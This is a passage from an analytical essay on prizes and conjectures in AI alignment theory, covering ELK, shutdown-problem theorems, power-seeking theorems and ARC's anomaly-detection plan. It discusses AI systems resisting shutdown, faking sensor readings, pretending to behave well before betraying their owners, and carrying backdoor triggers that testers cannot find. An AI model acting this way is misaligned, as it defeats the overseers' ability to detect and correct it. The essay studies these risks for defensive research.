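To defeat these versions, the judges supposed that the reporter could choose a whole imaginary world that fits the video. Many worlds fit, so the reporter can send the message by choosing among them. Developers could avoid irrelevant questions, such as what is on the far side of the moon, but the video also doesn't settle whether someone has tampered with the camera. The reporter might therefore answer that question in whatever way conveys the most information to the second AI.

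It may be impossible to encode messages like this efficiently. ARC considered the claim that it is possible a substantial new assumption, so proposals that forced the judges to make that assumption won prizes.

### Disputed counterexamples

These counterexamples are stories about how training could go, and people can disagree about whether a story is possible. Some entrants proposed penalising reporters whose internal workings would help another model predict what people believe. The judges answered that a human simulator could be obfuscated, meaning rewritten so that it works as before but nobody can use its parts. One entrant objected that obfuscation takes an absurd amount of computation, and cited an estimate of 10^27 years to obfuscate a circuit that multiplies two-bit numbers. ARC replied that obfuscation multiplies the computation a program needs by a constant, while the gap between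 simulation and translation can be arbitrarily large. The entrant accepted this as a counterexample under the contest's rules but still expected the strategy to work in practice.

In another dispute, the entrant had proposed learning which internal states go with each question and answer, then working backwards from a state to the most probable answer. ARC had rejected this along with the proposals defeated by steganography. The entrant pointed out that a model trained to match the true distribution of states gains nothing by hiding messages. After a long exchange, the judge realised they had been discussing the wrong one of the entrant's submissions. The judge agreed the right submission seemed more promising than the proposals steganography could defeat, and sketched a different counterexample that was "not yet a formal description".

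ARC said in its results that it made "many fuzzy judgment calls" and would not have time to correct mistakes. It also warned that failing to win was not a consistent sign that a proposal lacked value. But unlike most judged contests, ARC published the main families of proposals, covering about 90% of the entries, with the objection to each. Anyone can check whether a new idea answers those objections, even if they disagree with the judges about how serious the objections are.

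### The AI Alignment Awards

The AI Alignment Awards of 2022–23 covered two problems. The first was preventing or detecting goal misgeneralization, in which a system stays capable in new situations but pursues the wrong goal. The second was ensuring that powerful AI systems are open to being shut down. Entrants could solve either problem, define the shutdown problem more rigorously, or make progress in some other way.

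AI Alignment Awards received 118 submissions. Junior researchers screened them before Nate Soares, Richard Ngo and John Wentworth judged the best ones. An early version of the rules gave half the marks for explaining how an idea addressed a core problem, a quarter for understanding the problem, and a quarter for describing the idea's limitations. The organisers had advertised prizes of up to $100,000, but the largest of the seven final prizes was $16,000. The final prizes totalled $61,000, and each honourable mention received another $1,000. Open Philanthropy gave $75,000 towards the shutdown contest.

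Several winning entries were sketches or plans for research, and one was an experimental paper on language models. But the two largest shutdown prizes went to mathematical results. Maximilian Snyder won $11,000 for proving that no agent can always satisfy both of these conditions without having circular preferences:

- If two actions make shutdown equally likely, the agent prefers the one with the higher expected utility.
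- If one action is better than another both when shutdown happens and when it doesn't, the agent prefers the better one, however the two actions affect the chance of shutdown.

Four actions are enough to produce a circle:

| Action | Chance of shutdown | Utility with shutdown | Utility without | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 0 | 2 | 1.8 |
| B | 10% | 3 | 1 | 1.2 |
| C | 90% | 2 | 0 | 1.8 |
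| D | 90% | 1 | 3 | 1.2 |

The first condition makes the agent prefer A to B and C to D. The second makes it prefer B to C and D to A, so its preferences form a cycle. Soares expected the result to be useful for testing other proposals, since each must give up one of the two conditions.

### From a contest entry to a research programme

The $16,000 prize went to Elliott Thornley, a philosopher at Oxford, for two theorems and a proposed solution. With support from the AI Alignment Awards, Thornley later turned the theorems into a journal article, *The shutdown problem* (Thornley 2024). The article proves three theorems about an agent that can leave its shutdown button alone, try to prevent people from pressing it, or try to cause them to press it.

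The first theorem shows that, under six conditions, an agent that prefers to keep running will reliably try to prevent the shutdown button from being pressed, and one that prefers shutdown will reliably try to get it pressed. An agent with no preference either way would be safe, but the second theorem shows that such agents are rare. One example is an agent that discovers facts and, for any given running time, prefers more facts to fewer. It may run for a short or a long time and find from zero to five facts, so there are 36 ways to pair a short run with a long one.

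Suppose the agent has no preference between a short run with three facts and a long run with three. It prefers a long run with four facts to a long run with three, so it must also prefer the long run with four to the short run. For each short run, there is therefore at most one long run that the agent neither prefers nor disprefers to it, so the agent lacks a preference in at most 6 of the 36 pairs.

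In the third theorem, the agent accepts a loss to get an outcome it prefers. For example, an agent might prefer finding four facts today and five tomorrow to finding five today and two tomorrow. If it also prefers that second outcome to finding five today and being shut down tomorrow, it will give up a fact today to avoid the shutdown.

The second theorem assumes completeness, which means that between any two options, the agent either prefers one or is exactly indifferent. Thornley's solution drops this assumption. The agent has no preference between a short run and a long run, and adding a fact to either one doesn't create a preference. People can lack a preference between two careers in the same way, so that a slightly higher salary in one wouldn't decide the matter. The agent still prefers more facts among runs of the same length, so it can be useful. Thornley calls this condition Preferences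 Only Between Same-Length Trajectories, or POST.

*The Shutdown Problem: Incomplete Preferences as a Solution* is an updated and shortened version of the contest entry. It led to further exchanges, including one about Sami Petersen's complementary work in *What's Hard About The Shutdown Problem*. In a second theorem-based paper, *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, Thornley (2025) proves that POST and some other conditions imply that an agent maximises expected utility while ignoring how likely each running time is.

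In Snyder's terms, such an agent seems to give up the first condition. If it gives equal weight to the cases with and without shutdown, A and C are worth 1 to it, and B and D are worth 2. Its preferences are no longer circular, but it now chooses B over A, although both have a 10% chance of shutdown and A has the higher expected utility. Whether that loss is acceptable depends on how often real choices look like this one.

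*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) describes a test of the idea. Carissa Cullen and colleagues trained agents in gridworlds, simple environments made of squares, with a reward that discourages them from repeatedly choosing the same running time. The agents became nearly as useful as possible for each running time and showed almost no preference between running times. These agents are much simpler than the systems Thornley worries about. Still, within three years a judged entry had led to exact theorems and an experiment, though it is hard to know how much of this the prize caused.

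### The costs and benefits of judging

Judges have to read every entry. At an hour each, ARC's 197 ELK proposals would take one person five weeks of full-time work. The AI Alignment Awards reduced this work by asking for 500-word summaries first and using junior screeners. A commenter on the announcement thought it strange to expect meaningful progress from 500-word essays that students would judge first. Prizes also take up entrants' time, and a commenter on *We Should Run More EA Contests* worried that large prizes draw people away from more useful work.

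Judged prizes can pay much more than bounties. ARC paid 183 times as much for ELK proposals as for its matrix completion questions, and the natural latents bounties offered $1,000 in total. But the bounty questions were narrow, and someone had already spent a long time making them exact.

Entrants also have to trust the panel. The machine learning researcher Sam Bowman warned that large sums, subjective criteria and judges from a small community would look fishy to established researchers, even if the decisions were fair. The organisers of the AI Alignment Awards agreed that precise criteria and a more diverse panel would be better, all else equal, but thought that nobody had yet stated these problems exactly enough to allow precise criteria. Researchers also disagreed about whether the shutdown problem was still open. One who had worked on it argued in the comments that published proofs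 had mostly solved the technical side, and another replied that at least one of those proofs solved only a toy version.

Running a judged contest may be worthwhile if it helps find new researchers. ALTER said its main reason for offering the prize was hiring, and ARC wanted more people to understand its problem well enough to contribute. The AI Alignment Awards were mainly for people who had never worked on alignment. Even a failed proposal can help with this, because it shows how the entrant thinks. After the AI Alignment Prize ended, however, one of its organisers concluded that beginners need small, gradual rewards more than a competition, and suggested paying for study and mentoring instead.

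Judged prizes for alignment theory seem to have been rare in 2025 and 2026. The closest recent example is the part of ARC's estimation challenge that rewards new algorithmic ideas and allows entries written with AI. An AI model can now write a plausible ELK proposal in minutes, while a judge may need hours to find what is wrong with it, so it would be difficult to allow unlimited entries today, as the AI Alignment Awards did. If a bounty is for proving a statement in Lean, a computer can reject the invalid proofs.

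## How to state a conjecture whose answer would change a research plan

Alignment researchers have posed problems with very different degrees of precision, and the most exact ones have not always been the most useful.

| Problem | How exact | Prize | Outcome by December 2026 | Time taken | Who used the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logical uncertainty (MIRI, 2014) | A list of desired properties | None | Logical induction, a definition with an existence proof | About 2 years | Later researchers, who adapted it to decisions |
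| A space that maps onto its own policies (Garrabrant, 2017) | Exact | None | Special cases ruled out, original open | Over 9 years so far | Very few people |
| Eliciting latent knowledge (ARC, 2022) | Judged | $274,000 paid | No solution | A few months | ARC, to rule out simple approaches |
| The shutdown problem (AI Alignment Awards, 2022) | Judged | Up to $16,000 per entry | Several theorems | About a year | Thornley and colleagues |
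| Matrix completion (ARC, 2023) | Exact | $5,000 offered, $1,500 paid | Weaker version solved | About a year | ARC, slightly |
| No-coincidence conjecture (ARC, 2025) | Exact | None | Open | Almost 2 years so far | Two follow-up papers |
| Stochastic to deterministic latents (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) | Exact except for the constant | $500 | Proved | 16 months | Readers who improved the bound |
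| Maximal redund (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) | Exact except for the constant | $500 | Refuted | Under 19 months | Nobody publicly |
| Estimators that beat sampling (ARC) | Exact | None | One version refuted | About a person-year at ARC | ARC, which changed its priorities |
| White-box estimation (ARC, 2026) | Numerical score | $150,000 | Sampling did best in Phase 1 | 5 months of contest | The organisers, who changed the test networks |

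Precision lets people settle a question, but the answer will change a research plan only if somebody needs it. MIRI's questions about logical uncertainty were vague and carried no prize, but researchers still build on the answer. Hardly anyone has used the partial results on Garrabrant's question, even though it was stated exactly.

### From an intuition to a conjecture

It helps to begin with a setting that is simple to define but still covers a lot. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) chose circuits for its no-coincidence conjecture partly because they can express so much mathematics. Its example is Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. Suppose a circuit receives the whole numbers k, p, q, a and b, and outputs 1 if p + q = 2k and ab equals neither p nor q. Goldbach's conjecture is then the claim that for every k above 1, there are p and q for which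 the circuit outputs 1 for all a and b above 1.

Every term then needs a definition, and even this small example doesn't define "prime" correctly. No two numbers above 1 multiply to 1, so the circuit counts 1 as a prime and accepts 8 = 1 + 7. Requiring p and q to be above 1 fixes this. When nobody can define a term directly, as with ARC's "mechanistic", a conjecture can at least specify what something must do to qualify. In the comments on *Returning to ARC* (2026), Paul Christiano writes that an explanation of a chess program should predict how often the program wins from a given position, using less computation than playing the games.

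The order of "for every" and "there is" matters as much as the definitions. In the matching sampling principle, as Neyman and colleagues state it, for every type of network there is one estimator. For every setting of the weights, there is an explanation no longer than a constant times the number of weights. Given that explanation, for every ε, the estimator must be about as accurate as 1/ε² random samples and take no more time than they would, up to a constant factor. If the estimator could be chosen after the weights, it could have the answer built in. Because the explanation is chosen before ε, the same explanation must work at every level of precision.

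This version guarantees only that an explanation exists. Neyman and colleagues therefore wrote another, in which every training algorithm has a matching "explaining" algorithm that runs alongside it and takes at most a constant factor longer. If explaining a network took as much compute as training it, the total compute would double, which they consider a small increase if it avoids a catastrophe.

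The next step is to look for trivial resolutions. The first wording of the matching sampling principle had one, because the explanation could state the network's average output and the estimator could copy it. Neyman and colleagues fixed this by giving the network an extra input c, called the context, and asking for the average output at a randomly chosen c. If c has 100 bits, it has about 10^30 possible values, too many for the explanation to list the average output for each. ARC had already discarded earlier versions of its no-coincidence conjecture for related reasons.

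Small cases are an easy way to test whether a conjecture is plausible. Gillen and Harwood tested the natural latents conjecture this way. For two fair coins, they went beyond numerical searches and solved for what appears to be the best stochastic latent, expressed as a root of a degree-six polynomial.

These tests correctly suggested that the conjecture was true, but they gave a constant of about 1.82, when it is at least 1.948. Tests like these can also miss a failure that grows with size. In Pochuev's counterexample to the maximal redund conjecture, the error is roughly n times the permitted ε for a string of n bits. With three bits, this looks like a harmless factor of 3, so it is worth testing several sizes to see whether the ratio keeps rising.

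Whoever poses the problem should decide what a partial answer is worth. ARC had to loosen the terms of its matrix completion prize partway through the contest.

### What an answer is worth

Suppose a group gives a conjecture an 80% chance of being true. Its research plan is worth 10 if the conjecture is true and 0 if it is false, and an alternative plan is worth 5 either way. Without an answer, the group should follow its plan, which has an expected value of 0.8 × 10 = 8. If it knew the answer in advance, it would follow the plan when the conjecture was true and switch when it was false. The expected value would then be

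0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 5 = 9,

so knowing the answer is worth 1. If the group would follow the same plan whatever the answer, knowing it is worth nothing.

The whole gain comes from a possible refutation, since a proof would only confirm the group's existing choice. At 20% confidence, the group would already be following the alternative, and only a proof would make it switch.

| Confidence in the conjecture | Value without the answer | Value with the answer | Worth of the answer |
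|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 9.5 | 9.75 | 0.25 |
| 80% | 8 | 9 | 1 |
| 50% | 5 | 7.5 | 2.5 |
| 20% | 5 | 6 | 1 |

The answer is worth most at 50%, where the two plans look equally good.

Careless wording can eliminate this value. Suppose the plan depends on an informal idea rather than on the exact conjecture, and the group gives the idea an 80% chance of being right. If the idea is wrong, the conjecture is false. If the idea is right, the conjecture still has a one in four chance of being false because of an accident of wording. The conjecture is therefore true with probability 0.8 × 0.75 = 60%. After a refutation, the idea is as likely to be right as wrong, so both plans are worth 5. The expected value with the answer is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 5 = 8, the same as without it. If the chance of an accident were one in ten, the answer would raise the expected value by 0.6.

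The group still gets the full value if it can tell an accidental refutation from a real one. So ARC's researchers had good reason to study the counterexample from OpenAI's model until they understood what it showed.

An answer is also worth less if it comes late. If a refutation arrives after the group has used half its effort, and switching then yields only half the value of the alternative, the answer is worth 0.5 instead of 1.

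### Whether the answers would have changed anything

When ARC published its no-coincidence conjecture, it was unusually clear that a refutation might make it change direction. ARC already assumes that explanations exist, so only a refutation could change its plan. Unfortunately, a genuine refutation would also prove that P does not equal NP. If the chance of getting such an answer in time is 1%, the expected value of posing the question is only a hundredth of the answer's value. Publishing the conjecture did give other people a clearer statement of ARC's belief to examine.

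A proof of ARC's conjecture about estimators that beat sampling might have given ARC an exact target, and the refutation led it to change its priorities. ARC appears to have explained these consequences publicly only when it reported the counterexample.

Wentworth and Lorell were in the opposite position from ARC, because only a proof would change what they did. They recall using stochastic latents in an earlier paper, even though deterministic ones gave a cleaner theory, because they worried that the deterministic version would be too narrow to apply to the real world. When they believed they had a proof, they switched to deterministic latents and published a new version of the paper within two weeks.

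They also had a practical use in mind. *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)* explains that stochastic latents are relatively easy to look for in data, by finding three variables where any two are independent given the third. The theorem would justify looking for a deterministic latent behind each such triple. But the proof was wrong, and by the time Lorell had a correct one, the paper had used the deterministic definition for almost a year. The correct proof restored the claim that this definition was general enough, but came too late to inform the decision to use it.

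The answers in the other cases mattered less to research plans. No decision at MIRI appears to have depended on Garrabrant's question. Hilton and colleagues describe ARC's prizes before 2026 as either more pedagogical or less central to its agenda, which suggests that even a complete solution to the matrix questions would not have changed ARC's main plan.

ARC's 2026 contest is harder to assess. AIcrowd wrote that the organisers expected the best possible algorithms to avoid sampling, but that "the leaderboard will decide". After sampling did best in Phase 1, AIcrowd changed the networks to suit cumulant methods. This is a sensible way to encourage progress on those methods, but it makes the contest a weaker test of ARC's belief, and the organisers had not said publicly what result would count against it. ARC's prediction was also about the best possible algorithms, whereas a leaderboard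 ranks only those people have found.

Winer gave a clearer warning about another part of ARC's plan, which is to describe the structure that training adds to a network. ARC does not fully understand a single non-trivial example. Winer writes that continued failure on toy examples "will be a huge red flag", but does not say which examples or how long ARC should try. For mechanistic anomaly detection, an optional part of the plan, nobody has yet managed to write a well-defined conjecture.

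### Christiano's two bets

Christiano announced in 2026 that he had returned to ARC as executive director. He regards its work as a backup in case existing alignment methods fail before AI becomes broadly superhuman, to which he gives a 20–30% chance. ARC's success, he writes, rests mainly on two bets:

- Every computational phenomenon has a good explanation. Christiano thinks this is very likely to be true.
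- People can find good explanations of how neural networks behave without much more effort than it took to train the networks. He puts this at "less than 50-50".

The no-coincidence conjecture is about whether explanations exist. Christiano is already confident that they do, so an answer would probably be of relatively little value to ARC. He is much less sure that anyone can find them. The version of the matching sampling principle with an explaining algorithm addresses whether they can be found, so by the reasoning above, working on a precise form of it would be a better use of ARC's time. But that version still uses the word "mechanistic", which has no precise definition, so nobody can yet prove or refute it.

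Christiano gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers' work obsolete. Suppose, for illustration, that "very likely" means a 90% chance that explanations exist, and that the chance of finding them if they do is 45%. The chance that both bets succeed is then about 40%. If ARC needs both, it has only about a 25% chance of reaching its goals in time even when both succeed. An exact theorem about either bet would therefore leave much of the uncertainty, because ARC also has to build the methods, handle real-world data and finish soon enough.

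He still thinks the bet is worthwhile. Counting smaller benefits, he estimates that the next few years of ARC's work would reduce the risk of an AI takeover by a couple of percent of its current level, for example from 20% to 19.6%. He calls the bet "specific and falsifiable", and thinks that if ARC is going to fail, there is a significant probability it will find out within 6 to 12 months. Finding out early would free its researchers to do something else, which is part of what makes the bet attractive.

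The announcement does not specify which result would show that ARC had failed, but Christiano gives two clues in the comments. He writes that ARC is prepared to give up on any method that scales worse than training, and that explaining the AlgZoo models, a set of very small trained networks, would be "a huge milestone". One reader replied with an AI-written summary of private work, according to which the reader's method computed the accuracy of a 432-parameter AlgZoo model from its weights as about 95.3%, in agreement with sampling.

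Christiano says ARC has a fairly precise sense of what it means by "explain". But without a published test, outsiders can't tell whether their results would qualify. ARC could make its deadline checkable by naming a few AlgZoo models, the accuracy an estimator must reach on each within a set computing time, and what work ARC will stop if nobody succeeds by a given date.

### Setting the terms of a prize

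The value of an answer limits how large a prize should be. Suppose an answer is worth $10,000 to a sponsor, and a prize would raise the chance of getting it in time from 30% to 50%. The prize then adds 0.2 × $10,000 = $2,000 in expected value. The sponsor has a 50% chance of paying the prize, since it must also pay people who would have solved the problem anyway, so the expected cost is half the prize. A prize of up to $4,000 would therefore be worth offering.

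Before announcing a prize, a sponsor should have current AI systems try to prove both the conjecture and its negation. If they find a loophole in the wording, the sponsor can fix it without paying anyone, and if they find a real answer, no prize is needed.

Sponsors should offer the largest prize for whichever answer would change their plans. Wentworth and Lorell were waiting for a proof, so it made sense to promise the full $500 only for that. A group that already relies on its conjecture should pay at least as much for a refutation as for a proof.

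If a counterexample exploits only the wording, the sponsor should pay a smaller amount and correct the statement, much as the Clay rules allow. The sponsor should also decide in advance which features of the wording are intentional, as Fefferman did with the outside force in the Navier–Stokes problem. It helps to name a person who will rule on each claim and a deadline for the ruling. No one has publicly ruled on Pochuev's counterexample, so other people don't know whether the bounty is still available.

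When the answer includes a constant, the sponsor can set payments by its size instead of judging afterwards whether the result is good enough. For a $500 bounty, the sponsor might pay $100 for any finite constant, another $150 for the first constant below 100, and the last $250 for a constant of 3 or less. Solvers would then know before starting work that a constant of 1,771 would earn $100. The sponsor also has to specify whether the constant applies to each error separately or to their sum, since the two can differ by a factor of three.

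It is harder to decide how much prize money an intermediate idea deserves. Under the Alignment Research Center (ARC) guidelines for its algorithmic contribution prizes, each explanation must correspond to exactly one entry that the organisers' software has successfully scored. This ties the idea to a checkable result, although ARC still decides which idea is best. The guidelines welcome negative results and give contestants an extra week after the deadline only for writing.

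Publication terms are also worth setting early. Under the rules described in AIcrowd's *Townhall Summary & Recording*, winners must release their code under an open-source licence or lose the prize to the next eligible team. This makes the winning method public only at the end, when other contestants can no longer build on it. With Phase 1, AIcrowd introduced smaller awards of $500 to $5,000 for contributions to the community, which give people a reason to share something sooner.

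Contestants also need to know which tests decide the ranking. In *Phase 1 final evaluation question*, marius_binner asked whether entries could tune themselves to the 50 public networks. One entry had used exactly the same amount of computation on every private network but varying amounts on the public ones. For the final ranking in Phase 2, AIcrowd's rules require a run on new networks, with more added if the leading scores are too close to separate.

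Paperwork can affect who is able to claim a prize. A contestant in Ukraine warned that some documents might take longer to obtain than the 14 days allowed for returning them, and waited more than ten days for an answer about what to prepare. AIcrowd then said it would set the requirements case by case once it knew the winners. A sponsor can avoid this by publishing the payment methods, required documents and eligibility restrictions with the conjecture.

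## Objections to conjecture-driven alignment theory

A precisely stated conjecture can still be the wrong thing to work on. Some of the most detailed criticism of conjecture-driven alignment theory comes from people who spent years producing it.

### Theorems about ideal agents

Money and survival are useful for almost any goal, so one might expect AI systems with very different goals to seek power and resist shutdown. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) turned this intuition into theorems about reinforcement learning, in which developers train a system by rewarding what it does. The paper models the world as a finite set of states. A reward function gives each state a number, and an optimal policy is a way of acting that collects as much reward as possible.

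Suppose an agent can settle permanently in one of four states, either switched off or in one of three rooms. If it maximises its average reward over an unlimited time, it goes to the state with the highest reward. There are 24 ways to assign four different rewards to these states, and being switched off is best in only 6 of them. The general proof takes any arrangement of rewards in which being switched off is best and swaps that state's reward with a given room's, which makes the room best. Each arrangement that favours shutdown is therefore paired with a different one that favours staying on, so shutdown is best in at most half of all arrangements.

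The same reasoning applies to Pac-Man. Dying leads to a single final screen, while staying alive keeps thousands of outcomes available. Most reward functions therefore favour staying alive, even though few resemble the game's real score.

Turner and colleagues concluded that such agents "would generally stop us from deactivating them, if physically possible". They also conjectured that optimal policies tend to accumulate resources at the expense of everyone else. They acknowledged that their theorems cover only optimal policies in finite, fully observable worlds, but they expected the main conclusions to generalise.

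The theorems became part of the case that AI could permanently disempower humanity. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, lists the paper among academic defences of that concern, and notes that most later theorems of this kind build on its model. But applying it to a real AI system requires three more premises:

1. Trained systems behave much like optimal policies.
2. They pursue the reward that developers used in training.
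3. If most reward functions favour some behaviour, training will probably produce it.

Richard Ngo, who also judged the AI Alignment Awards, objected to the idea behind premise 1 in an online exchange with Turner. Ngo argued that an optimal policy for anything like the real world would need infinite computing power. He added that optimal humans would probably be born knowing enormous amounts, and that we can't learn how real people behave from this. Turner answered that optimal agents were a simplified first case, like a physicist's spherical cow. He later added a note saying that Ngo had been right and that not listening had been a serious error, although the theorems might still describe goals that a system represents internally.

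Premise 2 is disputed. In *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong*, Turner (2024) argues that in modern methods reward only controls how strongly each experience changes the network. Turner knew of no one who had trained a system that deliberately tried to maximise its reward, and regretted having "misdirected thousands of hours" on the power-seeking theorems. But in *Returning to ARC*, Christiano (2026) wrote that training might well produce systems that seek reward, and that the evidence of the past few years had made this look more likely. If Christiano is right, Turner gave up premise 2 too readily, but the argument still depends on the other two premises.

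Premise 3 has the least support. Turner's essay quotes an example by Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope, in which a network learns four-digit addition from a set of solved problems. Because there are about 20,000 possible sums, a typical function that fits the solved problems would get only about one in 20,000 of the remaining problems right. Real networks do far better because training doesn't pick functions at random, so counting the possible functions doesn't predict what a network will learn.

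Thorstad shows that the count also depends on how one divides the world into states. He replaces the switched-off state with "Dreamland", a large set of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that the agent can never leave. If Dreamland has ten states and there are still three rooms, Dreamland is best for 10 in 13 arrangements of the rewards. By the original reasoning, most agents would then choose to be harmless, and developers could solve the problem by telling them about Dreamland. If one replies that a sensible agent would value all ten states about equally, then the number of states is a poor guide to what agents will do, and the argument about shutdown relied on that number.

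Even an agent that wants power may not be willing to sacrifice everything else to get it. Thorstad would find more money useful but wouldn't rob a bank, because other things matter too.

Turner and Tadepalli (2022) gave the best reply, replacing optimality with a weaker condition. They call a decision procedure retargetable if changing its goal can redirect it towards different outcomes. For instance, an agent that picks at random between the two best of the four states isn't optimal, but averaged over the 24 arrangements it still chooses to be switched off only a quarter of the time. The weaker condition largely removes the need for premise 1, but the result still depends on counting possible goals as if they were equally likely. The theorems remain correct, and because their assumptions are listed, critics can identify exactly which ones fail for trained networks. However, the theorems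 are weak evidence about what those networks will do.

### Why a true conjecture might not save ARC's plan

David Matolcsi worked at ARC from October 2023 to January 2025 and left after becoming sceptical of its plan. Matolcsi explained why in three posts, which ARC linked to and recommended to its readers.

Matolcsi finds the no-coincidence principle dubious. One reason is the Hadamard conjecture, which says that a square table of 1s and −1s with mutually perpendicular rows exists for every size divisible by 4. Mathematicians overwhelmingly expect it to be true, but ARC's team could not find a simple reason for it. The main criticism is that even if everything has an explanation, ARC would still have to find the explanations efficiently and then use them to catch dangerous behaviour. ARC's *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?* had already identified finding them as the natural candidate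 for the plan's main technical risk.

Some facts have no explanation inside a network. For example, a language model follows "Barack" with "Obama" because it has learned that the two words go together. ARC's method has to accept such facts as given. But then it might also accept "the model behaves well when asked to" as given, and fail to detect a model that is only pretending to behave well.

A search for the deepest explanation could also explain too much. Suppose a model has learned that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth, but not that gravity causes both. The search might use all its compute rediscovering Newton's theory before it reached anything related to deception.

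Mark Xu of ARC replied that ordinary training already solves a similar problem, since a network learns which facts to memorise and which to derive from general rules without anyone specifying this. A well-designed search for explanations might make the same choices. Matolcsi answered that training favours whatever improves performance, but scheming may not affect performance at all. ARC's search must reliably explain scheming without wasting effort on everything else that doesn't affect performance.

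Christiano gave a bolder answer in 2026. ARC now wants to explain everything that follows from computation alone, and to accept as given only facts about outside data. If a chess program wins less often after losing its queen, that needs an explanation, because it follows from the rules and the two programs. ARC can accept without explanation that "Obama" often follows "Barack" in text, because that is a fact about the data. Good behaviour cannot be accepted as a simple fact of this kind, because "this model always behaves well" is about as complicated as the model itself.

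This draws a much clearer line than ARC had in 2025, and ARC can no longer excuse a failure on a chess program by calling the program's behaviour a brute fact. But it also makes the plan more ambitious, and ARC has not yet shown that it can find such explanations even for very small trained networks.

Using the explanations raises further problems. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection*, Matolcsi (2025) returns to the AI that guards a diamond. ARC hopes to explain why the cameras normally show the diamond, and to raise an alarm whenever they show it for a different reason. Suppose a thief attacks with a swarm of tiny robots, which never appeared in training, and the AI defeats them with its own swarm. The diamond is safe, but for a new reason, so there may be a false alarm. Missing a real betrayal would be worse. If an AI has behaved well only to gain power, it would betray its owners for the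 same reason, so the alarm might not go off.

ARC's proposed remedy relies on the contradictions that half-finished tampering leaves. If an AI has faked the pictures from two cameras and we remove half of its actions, one camera may show the diamond and the other an empty vault. If we remove half of an honest guard's actions, the thief may succeed, but the cameras will still agree. But the thief might also tamper with the cameras. Removing half of the guard's actions could then leave one camera undefended, so the pictures would disagree and the honest guard would look guilty. Matolcsi knew of no solution. In 2026, Winer could not "even begin to articulate" how anomaly detection would work, and ARC had mostly set it aside. *MAD Agenda*, a personal research page, sets out to propose concrete mathematical conjectures on the subject.

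ARC's other intended use is estimating the probability of rare catastrophes. Matolcsi's *Low probability estimation* describes a hypothetical model that misbehaves only when a prompt is extremely untrue, unkind and unnecessary. In a sample of 10,000 prompts, each property appears twice. If the properties are independent, all three occur together in 8 prompts per trillion. If they always occur together, the rate is 2 prompts per 10,000, or 25 million times as high. The true probability depends on the people who write the prompts, and the model's weights may contain no information about it. ARC usually replies that the estimate only has to be as good as what the model itself "knows", but after a year at ARC, Matolcsi still couldn't explain what that meant.

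Some triggers are easier to test for than others. Hilton's talk, also called *Low probability estimation*, uses the example of a model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032. Testers can write prompts with that date. But a model might instead behave normally until it sees the prime factors of RSA-2048, a 617-digit number chosen because it is hard to factorise. Testers who don't know the factors can't put them in a prompt, and random guesses would almost never be right. The estimated risk would be so small that training the model to reduce it would probably have no effect. ARC also acknowledges this problem, and Matolcsi knew of no proposed solution.

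Hilton thinks ARC's work is best justified by an intermediate goal, a theory of heuristic arguments that applies convincingly to neural networks, which would probably be useful for something. Matolcsi agreed that this would be exciting, and thinks some useful technique may emerge along the way. But Hilton came to accept that any realistic application also has to deal with facts learned from data. The replies make a reasonable case for continuing the research, but they don't show that the complete plan would work. Matolcsi puts the chance that it would at about zero.

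### Choosing problems because they can be made exact

Another reason Turner gave Ngo for studying optimal policies was that theorems about nearly optimal ones would be strictly harder. Mathematicians normally start with easier cases, but the worry is that researchers never move on to harder ones. Exact questions can lead to theorems and prizes, but many of the most important questions in alignment are not exact, so talented people may end up working on less important ones.

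One commenter on *Returning to ARC* gives the example of deciding whether an employee did what a manager wanted. The answer depends on the purpose of the request, whether the manager was mistaken, how other people were affected, and whether the employee could have asked. A complete account of the employee's brain wouldn't settle it. The commenter thinks researchers doing formal work tend to hide such questions inside an abstraction, such as a "catastrophe detector", and then reason rigorously about the rest. ARC has done this, since most of its theoretical work in late 2024, according to Matolcsi, assumed a slow but completely reliable detector.

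Christiano's approach leaves some of these judgements to people. An estimator could predict how likely it is that something would look horribly wrong to people investigating an incident, so no one would have to define "wrong" mathematically. This would be a major advance, but it would miss any takeover that investigators would not notice. Christiano accepts that some philosophical work remains.

Winer says the most neglected part of ARC's agenda is the question of what AI systems should be aligned to. ARC's excuse is that few people can work on this question productively until they know how ARC's methods would function. That is reasonable for a while, but it could justify putting the question off indefinitely. Hilton also preferred to solve the formal problems first, until Matolcsi's objections persuaded him that ARC should work on both to some extent.

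The objection applies less to people outside alignment. Winer points out that ARC can give one academic a problem about transformers, the networks behind language models, and another a problem from condensed matter physics. These people probably wouldn't otherwise have been working out what humans want from AI, so the field loses little by giving them exact problems. It loses more when ARC's own researchers choose to work on such problems.

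### Definitions that come too early

To prove a theorem, researchers have to choose definitions, sometimes before they understand the subject. Others then build on those definitions because they are exact, so a poor choice can shape a whole line of research. Turner thinks this happened with "reward", a word that suggests something the system wants. Ngo thinks studying some simplified models makes people understand the world less well, and cites behaviourism in psychology as an example. He compares an optimal policy to a cheat sheet, which looks like skill only in very simple cases.

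People who build AI systems often distrust this sort of reasoning altogether. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, thinks people who don't work with these systems every day badly underestimate how often neat stories turn out to be wrong.

The opposing view is that researchers find better concepts by trying to formalise poor ones. When Turner and Tadepalli extended the power-seeking theorems, they discovered that the proofs had never really depended on optimality. ARC's estimator changed in a similar way. The original version required somebody to choose which behaviours to provide arguments for. In the current version, one explanation covers all the structure created by training, and the estimator handles the unstructured details by using more computing power. Christiano believes this removes the problem of dividing a limited budget among competing explanations.

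People can learn from a bad definition only if they can see that it fails. ARC could see that its early conjectures about circuits were wrong, because they had trivial resolutions. Turner's theorems were true, so no one could tell from the mathematics alone that they described trained networks poorly. Ngo had to point that out, and Turner took a long time to agree.

Informal work has the same problem, though. Turner blames the wasted effort on the belief that reinforcement learning produces systems that seek reward, and traces part of its influence to Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, which argues in ordinary prose. The theorems relied on this belief, which came from informal arguments. Amodei's complaint is also about a vague argument with hidden assumptions, and theorems can help make assumptions explicit.

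### Theory and the pace of AI progress

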